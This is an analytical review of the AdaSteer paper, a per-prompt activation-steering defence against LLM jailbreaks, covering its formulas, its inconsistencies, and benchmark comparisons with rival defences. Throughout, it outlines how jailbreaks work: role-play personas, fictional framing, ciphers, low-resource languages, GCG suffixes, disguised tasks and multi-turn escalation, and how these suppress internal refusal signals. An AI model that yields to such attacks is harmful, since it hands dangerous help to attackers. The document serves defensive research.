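# AdaSteer: setting steering strength for each input to defend language models against jailbreaks

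## What problem was AdaSteer built to solve?

AdaSteer is a method for defending large language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a safety-trained model answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. While the model processes a prompt, AdaSteer adds vectors to the numbers the model computes internally, without changing its weights. These vectors push the model toward refusing or answering, and AdaSteer sets their strength separately for each prompt. Weixiang Zhao, Jiahe Guo and colleagues, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, Singapore Management University and the National University of Singapore, released the paper, *AdaSteer*, in April 2025. They presented it that November in Suzhou, China, at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing.

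Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests for X, where X is something dangerous. An attacker might instead ask for a scene in a novel in which an unscrupulous retired expert explains X to an apprentice, and the model writes the scene with the instructions in it. Other attacks put the request into a cipher or a language that safety training barely covered, or hide it in a task such as tidying up a LaTeX table. Attackers also use search algorithms such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which look for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model comply when added after the request.

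The usual defense against jailbreaks is more safety training. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation and that its success depends heavily on the quality and variety of the training data. AdaSteer instead uses activation steering, which changes the model's behavior without retraining it.

### Steering a model from the inside

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, then a small feed-forward network transforms the result and adds its output. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. The last token's activation can carry information about the whole prompt because attention draws on all earlier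 tokens, so researchers who want to know how the model is about to respond usually examine activations at or near that token.

Much work on the insides of these models assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. The standard way to find such a direction is difference-in-means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and on a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at one layer and one token position, and subtract:

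v = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

With two numbers per activation instead of thousands, if the harmful prompts average (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 2), then v = (2, −1). Steering adds a multiple of this vector to an activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ is the steering coefficient, or strength. In the toy case, λ = 1 moves the average harmless prompt to the position of the average harmful prompt, and λ = 0.5 moves it halfway there. Fixed-strength steering uses the same λ for every prompt.

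### One refusal direction, then several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this recipe to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get a candidate vector for each combination of layer and formatting token after the user's instruction. They then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts while changing other behavior the least. Erasing that one direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

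The same team found that GCG-style adversarial suffixes suppress this direction as the model processes the prompt. This suggests an obvious defense, which is to restore the direction.

Later work still uses refusal directions but has dropped the claim that there is only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for these directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They found several that work independently of one another, as well as cones in which every direction controls refusal. At any given rate of wrongly refused harmless prompts, a model steered with their optimized directions refused more harmful prompts than one steered with difference-in-means directions.

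Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. On Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Erasing one category's direction usually undid less than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed pool. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 categories together undid 70% to 87%, depending on the model.

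When Joad and colleagues added the directions, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together whichever direction they used, and the choice mostly affected the style of the refusal. Their main figures come from strengths so high that the model refuses nearly everything, which would hide any difference between directions, so the claim depends on their tests at weaker strengths. It also covers only directions found by averaging or from learned features, not the optimized ones of Wollschläger and colleagues. Together, the two results suggest that a better search for the vector can help, but that swapping one averaged refusal vector for another makes very little difference.

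### Harm and refusal as separate signals

In the original recipe, the model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so the two sets differ in both harmfulness and the model's response, and a single difference vector mixes the two. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues built AdaSteer on the idea, taken from earlier interpretability studies, that assessing harm and deciding to refuse are distinct processes and should each have their own direction.

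The most direct test of that idea came three months after AdaSteer, from an unrelated group. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Jiachen Zhao, Jing Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token after it. The researchers then looked at harmful instructions that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. Activations for these instructions grouped by whether the instruction was harmful at the last instruction token, but by whether the model had refused at the last formatting token.

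To separate cause from correlation, the team appended a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and had the model reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the normal reply of "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The flip to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a vector that merely triggered refusals would not produce it. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because "No" is itself a refusal-like word. A reader pointed this out under the team's own summary of the work, and the team agreed that the refusal direction may act at a shallow level, by eliciting such words.

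Jailbreaks seem to exploit the gap between the two signals, and different jailbreaks do it differently. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured three successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta:

- DAN, which gives the model a persona, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal in place.
- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active.
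- CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both, so that its prompts landed close to harmless ones.

The separation between the harm and refusal directions varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they nearly merge in the middle layers and become distinct only in the late ones, though Chua and colleagues found the same general structure in five model families.

When a harm direction is read at the end of the instruction, the raw reading can partly reflect how the sentence ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a check on such a direction across 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the last token explained the readings. The direction may still carry information about harm, and some agreement between models trained on the same data remained after a correction for the last token.

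### Why one strength for every prompt fails

Adding a refusal vector on every prompt stops jailbreaks but makes the model less useful for ordinary requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *AlphaSteer*, where they used an always-on refusal vector as a baseline for their own method. They ran three models against seven kinds of jailbreak and several tests of ordinary usefulness. XSTest is a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill time at an airport. AlpacaEval has a judge model compare the answers with those of the unsteered model, so 50 means no change. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. Each cell below gives the percentage without steering and then with the always-on vector.

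| Model | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 100 | 92.4 → 4.0 | 50.0 → 10.4 | 81 → 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 100 | 97.2 → 71.6 | 50.0 → 4.5 | 96 → 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 → 99.4 | 82.0 → 6.0 | 50.0 → 3.5 | 79 → 0 |

The Llama model refused every jailbreak and nearly every safe question. Qwen was the exception. It still answered most of the XSTest prompts but could no longer do arithmetic, so counting only wrongful refusals would have badly understated the damage.

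This is an extreme setting, strong enough to stop almost anything. A smaller λ would cause fewer refusals of harmless requests, but it would also stop fewer attacks. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tried refusal steering at strengths of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They chose 0.3 as the best defense with a tolerable increase in refusals, about 10 percentage points on XSTest. At that strength, steering cut the success rate of an easy attack, which rephrases the request in the past tense, from 35% to about 13%. It did little against a harder attack, Crescendo, which works up to the harmful request over many turns of conversation and still succeeded about 91% of the time, down from 99%. Lowet and Kurzeja also note that vectors of this type have no natural scale, so somebody has to run a sweep like theirs before choosing λ.

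Steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can also weaken its defenses against jailbreaks. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) examines this kind of steering. The steered models generally still refused plainly harmful questions, so they would appear safe on an ordinary safety test, but the robustness of a Llama 8B model against jailbreaks dropped by 35% to 55%. This is probably because a jailbreak prefix moves a harmful question's activations much closer to those of harmless questions, so steering the model to answer harmless questions tends to make it answer jailbreaks too.

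Jailbreaks also differ in how much steering they need. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strengths AdaSteer computed averaged 0.08 for GCG prompts and 0.22 for prompts from AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate readable jailbreaks. These values give an idea of the spread, though they are not an independent measurement of what each attack requires. A λ suited to AutoDAN would be nearly three times what GCG gets, and fixed-strength steering would apply it to every harmless prompt too.

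### Three ways to loosen the trade-off

One response is to refine the vector, which Sheng and colleagues call vector calibration. Researchers remove the components associated with false refusals, or keep only the principal ones, hoping that the refined vector affects only malicious prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues take a similar approach with their optimized directions. But these methods still apply the refined vector to every prompt at the same strength.

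Conditional steering addresses the problem by adjusting the steering strength, λ. A detector compares the prompt's activations with a threshold, and the method applies the refusal vector only if the prompt looks malicious. A harmless prompt is therefore left unsteered unless the detector misclassifies it, in which case it is steered at full strength. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, one conditional method scored zero on both sets of math problems with all three models, which they attribute to its rules misclassifying math problems as malicious.

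Better detectors exist. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector at first flagged 78% of harmless prompts placed in a jailbreak wrapper. Adding hard negatives, meaning harmless examples that are easy to mistake for attacks, reduced that rate to zero, and the finished defense held attack success to 3.3%. This result is encouraging, but it also shows how much detectors depend on someone thinking of the right confusing examples beforehand.

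AdaSteer instead varies the steering strength continuously. It uses the prompt's position along its two directions to compute one coefficient for a push toward refusal and another for a push toward answering. A prompt that a jailbreak has moved far from the refusing side gets a large push back, and one that looks harmless gets a compensating push toward an answer. Because there is no on/off threshold, a small error in measuring the prompt's position should make the steering slightly too strong or too weak instead of causing a needless refusal. Methods of this kind still depend on that measurement, so they have very little information for detecting attacks such as CodeAttack, whose prompts lie close to harmless ones on both the harm and refusal signals.

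## How does AdaSteer choose the strength for each input?

AdaSteer needs a short calibration for each model. After that, it computes two coefficients for every prompt: λ_r sets a push toward refusing, and λ_c sets a push toward answering. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues write the steered activation as

h′ = h + λ_r v_RD + λ_c v_HD

where v_RD and v_HD are steering vectors derived from a rejection direction (RD) and a harmfulness direction (HD).

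### Building the two directions

The calibration starts from three groups of plain prompts, none of them jailbreaks: harmful prompts that the model refuses, harmful prompts that it answers, and benign prompts that it answers. The harmful ones come from public collections such as AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. The benign ones come from OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that models tend to refuse. For each group, average the activations at the last token of the prompt, then subtract:

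d_RD = (average of refused harmful prompts) − (average of answered harmful prompts)

d_HD = (average of answered benign prompts) − (average of answered harmful prompts)

Both averages in d_RD come from harmful prompts, so their difference should mostly reflect whether the model refuses. d_HD compares only prompts that the model answers, so it should mostly reflect whether the prompt is harmful. Despite its name, the harmfulness direction points toward harmless prompts, so a larger value along it means a more benign prompt.

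Each layer has its own d_RD and d_HD, and AdaSteer uses all of them for steering. To measure a prompt, however, it reads each direction at just one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, those are layer 8 for RD and layer 13 for HD. The prompt's position along each direction is a dot product:

pos_RD = (h − average of answered harmful prompts) · d_RD

pos_HD = (h − average of answered harmful prompts) · d_HD

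On both scales, zero is the position of the average harmful prompt that the model answers. A prompt with a positive pos_RD lies in the direction of the refused prompts, while a negative pos_RD means the prompt is even further from refusal than that average. The units depend on the size of the model's activations, so positions and coefficients can't be compared between models.

### From position to strength

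Zhao and colleagues sum up how position relates to strength in two "laws", which are really regularities that they observed in three models:

- **Rejection Law:** the further a prompt lies in the negative direction along RD, the larger the λ_r needed to make the model refuse it.
- **Harmfulness Law:** the further a prompt lies in the positive direction along HD, the larger the λ_c needed to make the model answer it.

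AdaSteer turns each law into a formula:

λ_r = w_r · pos_RD + b_r

λ_c = w_c · pos_HD + b_c

AdaSteer then clips each strength to an upper and a lower bound, because steering harder past a certain point doesn't help and can garble the output.

The two formulas are straight lines with cut-offs, although the paper calls this step logistic regression. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, whereas these formulas give a steering strength. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) reimplemented AdaSteer in *PatchBench*, a benchmark for repairing jailbreak failures, and more accurately describe the formulas as "affine calibrations".

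AdaSteer then adds the two vectors, scaled by λ_r and λ_c, at every layer and every token. The coefficients stay the same throughout, but each layer has its own vectors. The method seems to need an unsteered pass over the prompt first, because the measurement at layer 13 has to come before any steering at layer 1.

### What the lines were fitted on

Safety-trained models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so answered ones are scarce and the calibration sets are very small. Zhao and colleagues used 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Gemma-2-9B, with equal numbers of refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones. They were surprised that so few were enough. But the average of the answered harmful prompts is both the zero point of the two scales and one end of each direction, and for Gemma it is computed from only five prompts in a space of several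 thousand dimensions.

To fit λ_r, the team took harmful prompts that the model had answered, steered them at increasing strengths, and recorded the strength at which the model began to refuse each one. They then fit the line to each prompt's position and recorded strength. To fit λ_c, they applied the λ_r push to OR-Bench prompts that the model had wrongly refused and recorded how strongly they had to push the other way before the model answered.

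They then adjusted both lines by grid search, trying many combinations of settings and keeping the best. The validation set for this search contained leftover OR-Bench prompts and four hand-written jailbreak templates: Dev Mode V2, Dev Mode + Ranti, BetterDAN and Evil Confidant. These were four of the five most upvoted templates on a jailbreak-sharing website, and the team kept the fifth, AIM, for testing. Because AIM closely resembles the validation templates, the ciphers, low-resource languages and optimized suffixes in the test set are a better check on whether the calibration transfers to new kinds of attack.

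The grid search may have changed the fitted lines substantially. A least-squares line always passes through the averages of its data. The answered harmful prompts have an average pos_RD of zero by definition, so a line fitted to them should have b_r equal to the average strength needed to make the model refuse them. That average must be positive, because the model answers all of them without steering. On Llama-3.1, however, b_r is −1.2. Either the grid search moved the line far from the original fit, or the code measures positions from a different zero. If the grid search moved it, four jailbreak templates and some OR-Bench prompts influenced λ_r on Llama more than the 15 harmful prompts did.

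### Two prompts on Llama-3.1

For Llama-3.1-8B, w_r is −0.02 and b_r is −1.2, with bounds of 0.08 and 0.22. As an example, we can assume that a jailbreak prompt from AutoDAN and a harmless question from XSTest each lie at the average position that Zhao and colleagues report for its group.

The AutoDAN prompt has a pos_RD of −74.84:

λ_r = −0.02 × (−74.84) − 1.2 = 0.297, which AdaSteer clips to 0.22

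The XSTest prompt has a pos_RD of −40.65:

λ_r = −0.02 × (−40.65) − 1.2 = −0.387, which AdaSteer clips to 0.08

So the jailbreak gets the strongest push toward refusal that the settings allow, and the harmless question gets the weakest. Even the weakest push is toward refusal, so λ_c has to offset it. The two prompts are far apart on HD, at −17.36 for AutoDAN and 18.36 for XSTest. Zhao and colleagues report an average λ_c of 0.03 for AutoDAN and 0.32 for XSTest.

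The λ_r line reaches its lower bound at a position of −64 and its upper bound at −71. The strength varies continuously over those seven units and is constant elsewhere. The average positions of the seven jailbreaks range from −26 to −75, so on Llama λ_r behaves much like a switch between weak and strong steering. If a prompt is in or near the seven-unit range, an error of a few units in measuring its position can change λ_r a lot, which weakens the argument that gradual steering tolerates small errors.

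GCG prompts lie at −26.36 on average, well above the ramp, so they get a λ_r of 0.08, the same as harmless questions. Their steering differs from that of harmless questions only in λ_c, which averages 0.01 for GCG prompts.

Some of the settings in the paper do not reproduce its own averages:

- On Llama-3.1, the stated cap on λ_c is 0.25, yet the reported averages for the two sets of safe but alarming questions are 0.32 and 0.30. The stated intercept of 0.25 also gives values that are too low for the jailbreaks. An intercept of 0.32 brings six of the seven to within 0.01 of the reported figures, so the team probably ran the model with different settings from the ones they listed.
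- The average λ_r for AIM on Llama-3.1 appears as −0.21, which is below the floor of 0.08. The minus sign is almost certainly a typo, because the formula gives 0.22 at AIM's average position.
- On Qwen2.5, the bounds on λ_r are the wrong way round, with an upper bound of 0 and a lower bound of 0.2.
- On Gemma-2, the stated bounds on λ_r are ±0.2, but the averages fit ±0.02. At the average XSTest position, for example, the line gives −0.076, while the reported average is exactly −0.020.

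None of this changes how the method works, but somebody who rebuilt AdaSteer from the paper alone would get the wrong strengths. They would also need the code, which Zhao and colleagues published in the MuyuenLP/AdaSteer repository.

### Does the second vector point in a second direction?

For the push toward refusal, the steering vector v_RD is simply d_RD. For the push toward answering, Zhao and colleagues do not use d_HD directly. They give this formula:

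v_HD = d_RD d_RDᵀ d_HD

The last two terms, d_RDᵀ d_HD, are a dot product, which is a single number. Multiplying d_RD by a number can change its length or flip it, but leaves it on the same line. In two dimensions, if d_RD = (2, 0) and d_HD = (−1, 3), the dot product is −2 and v_HD = (−4, 0), which loses the 3, the part of d_HD that is independent of refusal.

Substituting this into the steering formula gives

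h′ = h + [λ_r + λ_c (d_RD · d_HD)] d_RD

As the paper defines it, AdaSteer therefore measures a prompt along two directions but steers it along only one. The bracketed term is the net steering strength at a given layer. Steering along one direction conflicts with the paper's description of the method as steering along both, but it fits v_HD's stated purpose of canceling the refusal push on benign prompts, since a vector on the same line can do that directly.

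The paper's wording does not settle the matter, because it describes v_HD as the projection of d_HD along d_HD. That would just be d_HD, so one of the two labels must be wrong. Canesse and colleagues repeat the formula and describe it as the projection of d_HD onto d_RD, which is the natural reading. But they are restating the published method, so their description is weak evidence of what the original code does.

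The paper's formula also leaves out the division by the squared length of d_RD that a true projection requires. In the example above, that division would give (−1, 0) instead of (−4, 0). From the definitions, d_RD · d_HD is the average pos_RD of the benign prompts used to build HD. The benign test sets on Llama-3.1 average between −41 and −51, so −45 is a reasonable guess for this average at the layer where AdaSteer measures RD. With a λ_c of 0.3 and no division, the push toward answering would be about −13.5 times d_RD, while the push toward refusal would be 0.08 times d_RD. A model steered that hard would be unlikely to produce sensible text, so the code must rescale something, most likely by giving d_RD a length of 1 in the projection.

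The same dot product explains why Zhao and colleagues test v_HD with a positive coefficient and reverse it if it does not make the model more compliant. When benign prompts lie on the negative side of RD, as on Llama, the dot product is negative and v_HD already points away from refusal. When they lie on the positive side, as on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, v_HD points toward refusal and has to be reversed.

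HD is still useful because it supplies the measurement that separates an XSTest question from a GCG prompt on Llama. The dot product also differs from layer to layer, so λ_r and λ_c distribute their steering differently across the layers even though both act along d_RD. AdaSteer uses an estimate of harm to decide how much to adjust the model's inclination to refuse, but it does not directly change whatever part of the harm signal is independent of refusal.

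### How well the two laws hold

The paper's average λ_r and λ_c values cannot test the laws, because the formulas produce them. The positions are more informative. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' figures to give the range of average positions on each model for the seven kinds of jailbreak and the three sets of benign prompts. The jailbreak averages cover only the prompts that the unsteered model answered.

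| Model | Jailbreaks on RD | Benign on RD | Jailbreaks on HD | Benign on HD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −75 to −26 | −51 to −41 | −26 to −13 | 6 to 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114 to 133 | 122 to 133 | 40 to 55 | 37 to 43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 to 30 | 37 to 54 | 30 to 47 | 65 to 79 |

Of the models, Llama best matches the paper's account. Jailbreaks and benign prompts lie on opposite sides of zero on HD, as the Harmfulness Law requires. On RD, every jailbreak except GCG lies further from refusal than the benign prompts do.

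On Gemma, HD also separates the two groups well. (AutoDAN's average on HD, 30.39, is identical to its average on RD, so it may be a copying error.) The positions on RD differ from Llama's. All the jailbreaks have positive positions, so they lie closer to refusal than the plain harmful prompts that Gemma answers, and the benign prompts lie closer still. This helps the benign prompts because the slope of the line is negative, so a higher position means a smaller λ_r. The average λ_r for all three benign sets is below zero, which pushes these prompts away from refusal and leaves λ_c with less to offset.

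The Harmfulness Law fails on Qwen, where benign prompts tend to have smaller values on HD than jailbreaks, instead of larger ones, and the ranges overlap. The fitted slope (w_c = −0.06) therefore has the opposite sign from what the law implies, so AdaSteer pushes less toward an answer when a prompt has a larger HD value, which should mean it is more benign. AIM prompts get an average λ_c of 0.31, the highest of any group on Qwen and slightly more than the harmless XSTest questions get. RD does not separate the groups either. OKTest, another set of safe questions with alarming words, and Jailbroken, a set of attacks that use encodings such as Base64, both average 122.0 on RD and get a λ_r of 0.16.

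Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that HD does not clearly separate harmful from harmless inputs on Qwen, and they credit further tuning on the validation set for AdaSteer's good performance on that model. This explanation is fair, but it means the Qwen results are not evidence for the Harmfulness Law, though they may show that two measurements and a grid search make a useful defense.

Zhao and colleagues also state a broader form of the Rejection Law, in which jailbreaks further from refusal on RD are harder for the unsteered model to resist. Refusal rates without steering fit this pattern only loosely on Llama and nearly reverse it on Gemma. Llama refuses AutoDAN and Cipher, an attack that encodes the request, least often, and these two lie furthest from refusal. But it refuses 67% of the low-resource-language prompts and only 37% of those from ReNeLLM, which hides requests in tasks such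 as fixing a LaTeX table, although the ReNeLLM prompts lie slightly closer to refusal. On Gemma, GCG lies furthest from refusal of the seven attacks, yet the unsteered model refuses 90% of GCG prompts. With only seven attacks per model, these comparisons are rough, but they do not support calling the pattern a law.

Canesse and colleagues refitted the lines on four models, of which only Llama-3.1-8B was among the original three. The slope for λ_r is negative on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B, as the Rejection Law predicts, and positive on Mistral-7B. The slope for λ_c is positive on the Llama and Qwen models and negative on Gemma and Mistral. A negative slope for λ_c could mean that v_HD pointed toward refusal and nobody reversed it. This explanation doesn't work for the Mistral result for λ_r, because v_RD always points from answered harmful prompts toward refused ones. On that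 model, the fitted line gives prompts further from refusal a weaker push toward it.

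## Does it beat fixed-strength steering on safety and over-refusal?

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, models refused more jailbreaks on average with AdaSteer than with any of six other defenses. Two of the three models also answered more harmless questions with AdaSteer than without steering. It is less clear how much of this comes from varying the strength, because the team never ran AdaSteer's own vectors at a constant strength.

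Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against seven kinds of jailbreak: a role-play persona, readable prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, optimized gibberish suffixes (GCG), encodings such as Base64, ciphers, low-resource languages, and requests disguised as editing tasks. They applied each attack to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, though GCG probably had only 50, since all its scores are even numbers. Some of the calibration prompts also came from AdvBench, and the paper doesn't rule out that some requests appear in both sets. Any overlap would be small, because each model had at most about 30 harmful calibration prompts.

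GPT-4o judged the answers. The defense success rate (DSR) is the share of jailbreak prompts that the model explicitly refuses. The compliance rate (CR) is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions from XSTest and OKTest that it fully answers. Zhao and colleagues measured general quality by AlpacaEval win rate.

### The six rivals

Of the six, *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to ordinary fixed-strength steering. It pools the activations of harmful and benign prompts and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then keeps only the largest 5% or so of that direction's components and adds the result to the last token's activation, with the same strength for every input.

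Surgical also treats every input alike, but its purpose is to reduce over-refusal. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) computes a false-refusal vector from harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. The method subtracts the part that overlaps with the ordinary refusal vector, then removes the remainder from the model's activations. On Llama-2-7B, this raised compliance with a hard set of harmless prompts from 14.8% to 65.6%, while compliance with plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, rose from 1.6% to 5.4%.

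CAST and InferAligner are conditional methods. CAST, introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), tests each prompt against a condition vector, and InferAligner uses safety-related vectors.

The other two methods change how the model selects words, not its activations. ROSE suppresses the kind of response that a deliberately bad prompt would elicit. Self-CD, another method for reducing over-refusal, contrasts the model's word probabilities under prompts that emphasize safety.

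The comparison omits the simplest form of fixed-strength steering, a refusal vector that is always on. Judging by Sheng and colleagues' later results, this baseline would probably have scored higher than AdaSteer on DSR and much worse on everything else.

### What the scores were

The table gives the averages that Zhao and colleagues report, in percent.

| Defense | Llama DSR | Llama CR | Qwen DSR | Qwen CR | Gemma DSR | Gemma CR |
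| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.14 | 94.40 | 41.43 | 95.00 | 30.29 | 86.25 |
| ROSE | 79.86 | 90.45 | 45.00 | 97.00 | 50.86 | 81.75 |
| Self-CD | 55.00 | 93.75 | 37.57 | 96.00 | 31.57 | 85.25 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.57 | 91.45 | 69.57 | 92.15 | 41.57 | 83.35 |
| Surgical | 75.71 | 82.35 | 40.00 | 95.25 | 79.00 | 90.45 |
| InferAligner | 71.86 | 80.45 | 65.86 | 93.40 | 70.71 | 74.45 |
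| CAST | 63.43 | 95.00 | 42.00 | 95.60 | 34.14 | 81.95 |
| AdaSteer | 91.86 | 97.85 | 91.71 | 91.10 | 85.86 | 92.80 |

AdaSteer raised DSR by 50 to 56 percentage points. The sampling error over some 650 prompts is about one point, so the steered models clearly refuse far more of these attacks. AdaSteer beat the best rival steering method by 15 points on Llama, 22 on Qwen and 7 on Gemma. General quality fell little, with win rates of 50.0, 48.4 and 48.3. ROSE, a decoding method, came closer to AdaSteer's DSR on Llama than any other steering method did, but neither decoding method had a win rate above 3 on any model.

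The results for over-refusal are mixed. The share of harmless questions that the model did not fully answer fell from 5.6% to about 2% on Llama and from about 14% to 7% on Gemma. On Qwen it rose from 5% to almost 9%, and AdaSteer had the lowest compliance rate of all the methods tested. Nearly all of the increase on Qwen came from one of the two question sets, where compliance dropped from 94% to 87%. Zhao and colleagues label this set XSTest in one table and OKTest in another. It is probably OKTest, because the scores in that column are multiples of a third of a point, which fits OKTest's 300 questions but not XSTest's 250.

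AdaSteer's results are also more even across attacks, as one would hope from a method that adjusts its strength to each prompt. Its lowest score on any attack is 75%, whereas on each model every rival steering method falls to 44% or below on at least one attack. GCG is a partial exception. On Gemma, AdaSteer reduced refusals of GCG prompts from 90% to 86%, though the drop may be only two prompts. On Llama, three of the six rivals did better against GCG. These results are unsurprising because, on both models, AdaSteer's average push toward refusal is weaker for GCG prompts than for those of the other six attacks.

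One number in the Llama results is probably a misprint. The seven scores listed for the undefended model average 44.57, but the printed average is 38.14. The average would be 38.14 if the model's refusal rate on low-resource languages were 22% instead of the printed 67%. A rate of 22% is also more plausible, because at 67% four of the six rival defenses would have made Llama less likely to refuse these prompts. If 22% is correct, the language prompts no longer contradict the broad form of the Rejection Law, in which attacks further from refusal are harder to resist, and AIM becomes the main exception on Llama.

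The Surgical baseline also looks odd. Erasing a false-refusal vector should make a model answer more harmless questions without making it refuse many more jailbreaks. On Llama, Surgical made the model answer fewer harmless questions and refuse many more jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues may have combined it with an added refusal vector, which the original Surgical paper also describes, but they don't say so in their summary of the baseline. On Qwen, Surgical changed almost nothing, as one would expect from the original method.

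### What counts as a successful defense

To compute DSR, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and the answer and asked whether the answer explicitly rejects the question. They did not ask whether the answer was harmful, so a garbled reply, a misunderstanding of the request or a harmless change of subject counts as a failed defense.

This matters most for the cipher attack. All three undefended models scored 0 on it, but they may not have given harmful help every time. Models of this size may be unable to read an enciphered request, and may answer with nonsense or repeat part of the prompt. AdaSteer raises the score to between 75% and 88%, but some of that gain may come from replacing useless replies with clear refusals, which is arguably better for the user but doesn't prevent any harm.

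Dropping the cipher attack changes the comparison quite a lot:

| Model | AdaSteer, other six attacks | Best steering rival, other six attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5 | 86.7 (Surgical) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3 | 76.8 (InferAligner) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.7 | 89.8 (Surgical) |

On Llama, AdaSteer's lead falls by more than half, and on Gemma, Surgical moves slightly ahead. AdaSteer still does better overall than Surgical, whose CR was 15 points lower on Llama and whose win rate was only 39 on Gemma. On Qwen, AdaSteer stays well ahead. It refused 96% of the requests disguised as editing tasks on that model, and no other method refused more than 11%.

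The other attacks, particularly Base64 and low-resource languages, could have the same problem to a lesser degree. Using a judge to score the harm in each answer would show how much of the improvement is real protection. Shen and colleagues define DSR as the share of harmful prompts that the defense blocks, so the DSR figures in the two papers are not directly comparable.

CR has a different weakness, which is that it ignores the quality of answers. The instructions to GPT-4o define full compliance as any direct attempt at an answer, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is". ROSE had the highest CR on Qwen, 97%, but a win rate of only 1%. The win rate comes from different questions, but a model whose ordinary answers lose 99 times out of 100 is unlikely to answer XSTest's questions well. CR measures whether a defense avoids causing refusals, so the win rate is also needed to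 judge whether the answers are still useful.

### What each vector contributes

Zhao and colleagues ran three ablations, which are versions of the method with one part removed or replaced. Each cell gives DSR, CR and win rate.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full AdaSteer | 91.86 / 97.85 / 50.0 | 91.71 / 91.10 / 48.4 | 85.86 / 92.80 / 48.3 |
| Without the rejection vector | 39.57 / 98.55 / 50.7 | 46.00 / 96.55 / 48.8 | 56.57 / 88.65 / 50.0 |
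| Without the compliance vector | 91.57 / 74.35 / 45.7 | 92.86 / 79.60 / 36.4 | 92.14 / 90.15 / 33.1 |
| Reversed rejection vector in place of the compliance vector | 92.14 / 95.20 / 47.0 | 87.43 / 90.55 / 48.1 | 91.43 / 96.60 / 46.0 |

On Llama, removing the rejection vector eliminates the defense. If only the compliance vector is removed, the model still refuses just as many jailbreaks, but it fails to fully answer a quarter of the harmless questions. An adaptive push toward refusal is therefore not enough on its own, at least with these settings, which keep that push at 0.08 or higher on Llama.

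On the other two models, Qwen and Gemma, the compliance vector also increases refusals of some attacks, because AdaSteer can give it a negative coefficient (λ_c) that steers the model toward refusal. On Qwen, requests disguised as editing tasks get an average λ_c of −0.48. Compared with no steering, the compliance vector alone raised their refusal rate from 3% to 51%. AIM prompts get an average of +0.31, and their refusal rate fell from 92% to 25%. On Gemma, the average λ_c is negative for all seven attacks, and the compliance vector alone nearly doubled DSR.

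CR is also misleading for Gemma without the compliance vector. This version answered more of the harmless questions than the undefended model, but its win rate fell to 33.

The last ablation replaces the compliance vector with the reversed rejection vector. The results are close to those of the full method, with a DSR of 92.14, a CR of 95.20 and a win rate of 47.02 on Llama. This is expected if the compliance vector already lies along the rejection direction, as the published formula implies. On Gemma, the simpler version beat the full method by almost 6 points on DSR and 4 on CR, but its win rate was 2 points lower.

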